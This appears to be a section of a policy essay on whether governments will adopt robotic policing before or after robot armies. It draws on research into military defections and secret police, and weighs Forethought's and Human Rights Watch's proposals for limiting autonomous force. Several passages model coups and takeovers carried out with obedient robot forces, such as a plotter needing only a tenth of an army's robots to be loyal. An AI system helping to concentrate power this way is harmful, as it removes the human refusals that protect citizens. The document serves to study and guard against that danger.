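| Warning | Traffic robots in China; loudspeaker drones in Turkey | The Hangzhou robots choose whom to warn; officers use the drones | Drones that urge soldiers to surrender | Pilots |
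| Carrying | Bomb-disposal robots, with tools or phones | An operator | Over 30,000 supply and evacuation missions a month in Ukraine | Usually one operator per robot, with some driving by AI |
| Detaining | Very little; some Chinese robots follow suspects or fire nets | Partly autonomous, with officers making the arrest | A few surrenders to robots | Operators, then soldiers who take custody |
| Dispersing | Tear-gas drones in Israel and India | Pilots | Israeli army turrets in the West Bank | Soldiers choose the target, and AI tracks it |
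| Killing | One known American case, in Dallas | An operator | Daily, mostly by aerial drone | People choose most targets; some drones steer themselves at the end |

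## Whether police robots should come before or after military ones

Armies are well ahead of the police at using machines to kill people and carry supplies, but neither has a robot that can reliably take someone into custody. Forecasting that armies will stay ahead is different from recommending that governments hold police robots back, and someone could do one without the other. For example, someone could expect a dictator to buy police robots before military ones and still hope that every manufacturer refuses to sell them to him.

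A traffic robot in Hangzhou is already a police robot of a kind, so "first" needs a definition. This section compares the year when robots could do most of an army's fighting with the year when they could do most of a police force's physical work. There are reasonable arguments for every possible order.

### Why police robots might come later

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| Rival states force armies to automate | The pressure favours whatever wins wars, which may be drones and missiles rather than robots that hold ground |
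| No rival forces the police to automate | A government that fears its own people has a rival at home |
| A robot's mistakes cost a government more at home than in war | The people who suffer from the mistakes may have no say in the decision |

Suppose that robots available in 2029 have a 5% chance of a disastrous malfunction, and that waiting until 2032 would cut this to 1%. If an army's rival buys in 2029, waiting might raise the army's risk of losing a war by ten percentage points, so it buys at once. The rival does the same for the same reason, although both would be safer if both waited. A police force offered the same robots would lose little by waiting beyond three more years of officers' wages. Forethought expects the pressure on armies to grow much stronger once millions of AI researchers are designing weapons, because equipment will go out of date so quickly.

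The objection about a rival at home is serious for dictators. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders in their own governments removed 205 of them, popular uprisings removed 32, and foreign intervention removed 16. The typical dictator therefore has a reason to automate quickly, but he would need a robotic palace guard that his generals can't win over more urgently than a robot for every police station.

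A ruler has to match the improvements that foreign armies make to their robots every year, but he can put off buying police robots while there is no unrest, because protesters have no weapons programme to keep up with. If he waits until mass protests begin, though, he will probably be too late, because uprisings can succeed in weeks and factories need months to fill a large order. A cautious ruler would therefore buy early.

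The premise that policing mistakes do more political damage than military ones holds best in democracies. A mayor might lose the next election over a baton round that blinds a student, while a similar error on a distant battlefield may never reach the news. In a dictatorship, the same injury harms the ruler politically only if people react to it.

### Why a ruler might want them earlier

| Premise | Objection |
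|---|---|
| Rulers depend on people who may refuse to fire | They have cheaper ways to keep those people loyal |
| Robots would end that dependence | Robots create a new dependence on the people who run them |
| A domestic opponent has no jamming or artillery | Crowds have simpler countermeasures, and dealing with them takes gentler skills |
| A ruler is free to replace his enforcers | Officers who would lose their jobs may stop him |

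Security forces refuse orders often enough to worry a ruler. Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), an article that preceded their book, counted defections only when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale. Such defections occurred in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones. The article also reports that defections made nonviolent campaigns 46 times likelier to succeed, a figure that compares odds rather than probabilities. If a campaign's odds of success were 1 to 10 without defections, they would be 4.6 to 1 with them.

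These numbers allow a crude estimate of how much loyal robots would help rulers. Out of 100 nonviolent campaigns, about 53 succeeded, 28 of them with defections and 25 without. If robots had replaced all the soldiers and police who defected, and all 28 of those campaigns had failed as a result, the success rate would have dropped to about 25%, close to that of violent campaigns (26%). The other 25 campaigns would still have succeeded because they did not depend on defections. In many of the 1989 revolutions in Europe, for instance, officials and other civilians withdrew their support even though the security forces did not defect.

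The estimate probably exaggerates the value of robots, because soldiers may change sides when they see the government is already losing. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their design can't establish causes, since it doesn't track the order of events. They also warn that their data may leave out campaigns that governments crushed at the start. Loyal police presumably crushed many of these, so refusal is probably rarer across all protests than in the famous ones.

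Stephan and Chenoweth expected nonviolent methods to produce more defections, but found no significant effect. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2026), in *Disaggregating Defection*, attribute the mixed evidence partly to measures that combine different kinds of disloyalty. When they separated the kinds, they found that nonviolent campaigns made only certain types of large-scale loyalty shift more likely. They explain the pattern by what soldiers stand to lose from repressing people, fighting or leaving, whereas a robot has nothing to lose from any of these.

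Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, in *Mass Protests and the Military* (2018), examined forty cases between 1946 and 2014 in which a dictator facing mass protests depended on his army. Whether the soldiers used violence was closely related to the type of regime and the army's past human rights abuses. Croissant and colleagues left out protests that met little repression, because they assumed that a dictator turns to the army only after his police have failed. If that is right, police robots could be more valuable to him than military ones, because he wouldn't have to rely on the army's loyalty if they could disperse the protesters.

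A ruler also has reason to avoid finding out whether his soldiers would fire on a crowd, because soldiers who refuse may take power for themselves, as Egypt's army did in 2013, two years after it abandoned Hosni Mubarak. In Dawson College's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* (2017), Chenoweth cites Egypt to warn that defections don't always bring real change.

### General Xu's refusal

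On 18 May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian left hospital to receive orders in Beijing. His superiors told him to send 15,000 soldiers of the 38th Group Army into the city by 20 May, with 200 to 300 armoured vehicles and "other weapons". When he asked what these were, they told him heavy machine guns. Xu replied that the protests were a mass political movement and needed a political solution. If the government had to use force, he said, the police and the People's Armed Police should be enough, and the army could wait in the suburbs as a deterrent.

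The details come from Xu's court martial, which Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates to 17 March 1990. A six-hour video of it appeared online in November 2025. According to the transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), Xu told the court that battle lines are clear in combat, but that here "good people and bad people are mixed together". Xu, a general, was describing the problem of discriminating force. An obedient robot in his place would have had the same difficulty telling people apart, but would have followed the order to go in.

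Xu's refusal didn't stop the army. Under pressure from his superiors, he telephoned the order to his unit's political commissar and said he couldn't command the operation himself. The 38th went into Beijing under other officers, and its soldiers were among those who opened fire on the night of 3 June. Xu told the court that he had not obstructed his troops, but he went to prison. A government with many generals can survive one general's refusal without any robots. It is in danger only if many people refuse at once or if nobody is willing to take their place.

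### Cheaper ways to get obedience

Rulers can also make refusal less likely by training separate forces for separate jobs, so that conscripts never have to face a crowd. Peace Science Digest summarises a study in which an average country's likelihood of defections fell from 76% to 14% when its security forces went from minimal to moderate specialisation of this kind. China expanded the People's Armed Police after 1989 and trained it for riots, much as Xu's advice implied.

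Another method is to fill the forces with people who owe everything to the ruler. *Personalization of power and mass uprisings in dictatorships* finds that personally loyal security forces increase repression and help dictators survive uprisings. By its account, the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011 toppled only four dictators because the region was full of such forces. An earlier study by Grundholm (2020) found the opposite, that dictators with highly personal rule were more likely to fall, so a ruler can't count on this method. He can also offer money and threaten punishment. GIGA, a German institute, describes research on Burma, Sudan and East Germany which found that dictators fell when their officers stopped believing the promises and threats. Another option is to bring in foreign militias, as Iran's rulers did in January 2026.

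These alternatives weaken the case for expecting police robots early, because a government that worries about its riot police can raise their pay instead. If a rival has a robot army, the government may have no substitute for military robots of its own.

With robots, the government would also have to worry about whether the engineer who controls their software will obey. If that engineer refused an order, the government could lose the whole force, whereas a captain's refusal loses it one company of soldiers for the day. The engineer would also be harder to replace.

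A ruler also has to survive the period between ordering the robots and receiving them. His officers will know that 5,000 loyal machines threaten their careers, and for some time they will still have all the guns. In 1966 Ghana's army overthrew Kwame Nkrumah, and one of the plotters' stated grievances was that he favoured his presidential guard. A ruler might reduce the danger by promising officers that the robots will only help them, by using the robots for traffic duty first, or by keeping the officers on full pay without duties.

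Hong Kong's protesters used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers to frustrate cameras, according to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. These can stop a robot from recognising someone, but they won't blow it up. Facing weaker weapons would make police robots arrive sooner only if the need for toughness is what delays them, and for arrests the harder problem is restraint.

### Guarding against generals or against crowds

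Sheena Greitens's *Dictators and their Secret Police* (2016) argues that autocrats can't organise their security forces to give the best protection against both coups and uprisings. To prevent a coup, a ruler splits his forces into rival agencies and recruits from a narrow group, so that no agency can overthrow him by itself. To prevent an uprising, he needs a single agency that pools its information and recruits widely enough to know what people are planning. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had many overlapping agencies with nobody to coordinate them, while East Germany relied on the Stasi.

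According to Greitens, whether a government has rival security agencies or a unified one affects how many people it kills. Agents of rival agencies have incentives to escalate violence and know too little to pick their targets, whereas a unified agency can watch people and stop the organisers early. Watching people takes a lot of staff. East Germany had one security officer for every 166 people, compared with one for every 5,830 in the Soviet Union.

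Robots and AI seem to offer dictators a way out of this dilemma. Software could do much of the Stasi's watching, and a unified robot force would have no ambitious colonels. But anyone who gained control of its command system would control the whole force at once, whereas a plotter inside the Stasi would have had to win over many people. A ruler who fears coups might therefore divide his robots among several agencies with different software, which would make them worse at suppressing an uprising that spread from city to city. He might use robots to guard his palace years before he trusted anyone to run a national robot police force.

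This prediction is hard to test on a particular ruler. *A Roundtable Review of Dictators and their Secret Police* (2017) includes the criticism that applying Greitens's theory requires evidence of what leaders feared, and that it is risky to infer their fears from how violent they were. A purchase of robots would be similarly ambiguous, since robot guards can protect a ruler from both popular unrest and a military coup.

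### Turning a robot army inward

The two dates could also nearly coincide, because a government might use the same machines for both jobs.

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| An arms race or an industrial boom produces a large stock of general-purpose robots | Many military machines will be drones and missiles, which are no use for arresting people |
| New software can prepare the robots for police work | Software can't give hands to a gun platform, and somebody has to test it on people who struggle |
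| Whoever commands the robots can order them home | Rules on command, or a foreign threat, may keep them where they are |
| A force that can seize the capital can control the country | Holding a few buildings for days is much easier than policing a country for years |

In his AXRP interview, Davidson gives an American version of Forethought's illustration. In it, an army buys robots to keep up with a rival, and the robots obey the head of state. When protesters later fill the streets, the president orders the robots to clear the streets. Davidson expects him to send people home rather than shoot them all, because a president who wants to look legitimate will use no more force than he needs.

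Davidson also thinks that a plotter might need only 10% of the robots to be loyal, provided that the other 90% do nothing during a constitutional crisis. He bases this on Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, which argues that a coup succeeds when soldiers come to believe that it already has. Such a plotter would benefit if the other robots were programmed to stand still when they can't tell which orders are lawful, an apparently safe design that engineers might well choose.

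Suppose an army has a million robots, and 100,000 of them have the arms and mobility for police work. If 70,000 of those are needed against a foreign threat, the ruler can bring 30,000 home. Rewriting their rules on the use of force might take an afternoon. If 500 mechanics spend two hours on each robot, they can replace all the machine guns with something less deadly in 15 working days. Those 30,000 robots are sixty times the 500 that might storm five buildings, but only about an eighth of the 233,000 needed for ordinary policing in a country the size of the United States.

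A robot army could therefore lead to a coup by robots almost immediately and a robotic police force much later. The gap would shrink if the ruler could also seize the robots in warehouses and on building sites. Forethought describes a related danger in which the head of a company, not a president, orders a huge workforce of general-purpose robots to build tiny drones that take over the capital.

Conversion works in the other direction too. A government that ordered 2 million police robots would have to pay for the factories, battery plants and repair crews that a robot army also needs. If the first big orders were for internal security, military robots might quickly follow police ones.

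### Three kinds of country

A democracy in an arms race will probably have a robot army years before robotic policing. Its generals can justify robots by pointing to a rival, while its police chiefs have to persuade voters, councils and insurers. Police officers also rarely refuse lawful orders, so replacing them solves no urgent problem for an honest government. In an emergency, however, the government could use the army's robots for policing within days of their entering service. Police robots could come first if the rivals agreed to limit military robots while civilian companies kept making cheap humanoids. They might also come sooner if human officers couldn't handle a wave of attacks, such as criminals using swarms of small drones.

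A secure one-party state, such as China today, will probably start with mild police robots. These are already on China's streets, and local officials can try them without asking voters. A robot army would come next, since such a state may be in the same arms race as the democracy. Robots that could replace human enforcers would come last, because the government already has large, specialised and mostly obedient forces and little reason to unsettle them. A refusal like Xu's, but by whole units, could give it a reason to replace them. So could a shortage of young recruits, although that would also push the army to automate.

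A weak dictatorship that imports its robots is the kind of state most likely to use them at home first. Suppose it has 15 million people and pays €50,000 for each robot. A guard of 500 robots would cost €25 million, which even a poor government could afford. A force able to handle severe unrest would need about 90,000 robots and cost €4.5 billion, which is probably too much, and a robot army able to beat a well-armed neighbour might cost even more. The government would probably start with a robot guard, then add some riot units in the capital, and perhaps never acquire a robot army or a national robot police force.

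So far, however, such rulers have bought military machines first. Mali and Burkina Faso, both under military rule, have used Turkish armed drones against insurgents, and neither is known to have a robot guard. A few drones are not a robot army as defined here, but they show that a ruler facing a rural rebellion may care more about fighting it than about guarding the square outside his palace. A war with a neighbour would strengthen the preference for military machines.

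The supplier could also reverse the order by refusing to sell, or by selling and then withholding updates and spare parts. Davidson suggests that arms companies haven't staged coups partly because soldiers have to operate their weapons and partly because armies buy from several companies. A dictator whose autonomous robots all come from one foreign maker has neither protection. He would be a little like a ruler who relies on mercenaries. In 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, Russia's best-known mercenary commander, marched his men towards Moscow.

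### What governments ought to limit

A country that gives up military robots by itself may lose a war, but no foreign army can take advantage of a country that gives up robotic policing. This is the main reason to expect police robots to come later than military ones in democracies, and it is also a reason for holding them back. A country could do so without waiting for a treaty, though it would lose some savings and perhaps some lives that robots could have protected.

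Limits on police robots need not ban all of them, since a bomb-disposal robot threatens nobody's liberty. The danger comes from robot forces large and independent enough to work without human enforcers, who can refuse orders. Refusal isn't always admirable. In the American South, many local police refused to protect Black citizens whom they were legally required to protect, and robots that followed the law would have done better. The case for limits therefore depends on the robots obeying a person rather than the law.

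Forethought's 2025 report recommends that no individual control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would have to pass through several officials or be approved by several senior ones, possibly with a judge able to veto them. The report also recommends that armies develop their systems with AI from more than one provider. Forethought's 2026 policy ideas include a cap on how much autonomous force one person may command, and geofencing, which would stop a weapon from working in certain places. Both publications call for government AI to follow the law.

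Suppose a coup takes 2,500 robots and nobody may command more than 250. A plotter then needs ten commanders, any of whom might refuse or report him, so the cap restores some of the protection that human soldiers provide. Using several providers resembles what the dictators Greitens studied did when they split their forces to prevent coups. She found that splitting forces led to more violence against civilians, but robots wouldn't necessarily share the motives of the human forces. Split robot forces might still coordinate poorly, which would be a problem in a riot.

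If AI must follow the law, someone has to decide what a robot should do after it refuses an order. Xu's lawyer argued that his client had only declined to act and had not obstructed the troops. If a robot only declines, the ruler can give the order to another one that will obey. Forethought would also have AI systems alert independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup. A false alert could itself cause a crisis, so the makers would have to test the alert system at least as carefully as the robot's aim.

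Limits on military robots alone would leave police robots unrestricted. The command rules in Forethought's 2025 report name only military systems, although its rules on following the law and avoiding partisan use would also apply to the police. Its 2026 publication includes law enforcement among the areas that need rules, but proposes the cap and the geofencing for autonomous weapons. If the interior minister had sole command of 5,000 police robots, the plotter in the example could recruit him instead of the army's ten commanders. A ruler could also put the police robots under his own command. In 2016 Vladimir Putin moved Russia's interior troops and riot police into a new National Guard that answers directly to him.

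The military rules would have to change to work for the police. A geofence can keep an army's robots out of cities, but police robots have to work there, and three officials can't approve every arrest. A limit on numbers would be more practical. For example, a sergeant might be free to send two robots to a burglary but need a mayor and a judge to agree before sending 200 to a square. Forethought prefers rules that don't slow military adoption much, since a democracy has to survive foreign competition. That concern hardly applies to the police, so their limits could be stricter than the army's.

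Human Rights Watch wants a treaty for both war and policing that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and regulate other autonomous weapons. The treaty would also include a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. Because that duty would apply to conduct rather than to particular systems, it might cover an unarmed robot that pins a man to the ground, which a ban on weapons could miss.

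Such a treaty would keep people in a position to refuse orders, but it wouldn't determine how many people are required or whom they obey. A president with 500 loyal operators could comply with the rule on human control and still send remotely controlled robots against every large protest in the country. Forethought's limits deal with that danger better than the treaty does, but they are weaker against robots that choose their own targets on orders several officials have properly approved. A country would need both kinds of rule for its police as well as its army. The police rules would be easiest to pass before any ministry had a robot force to lose.
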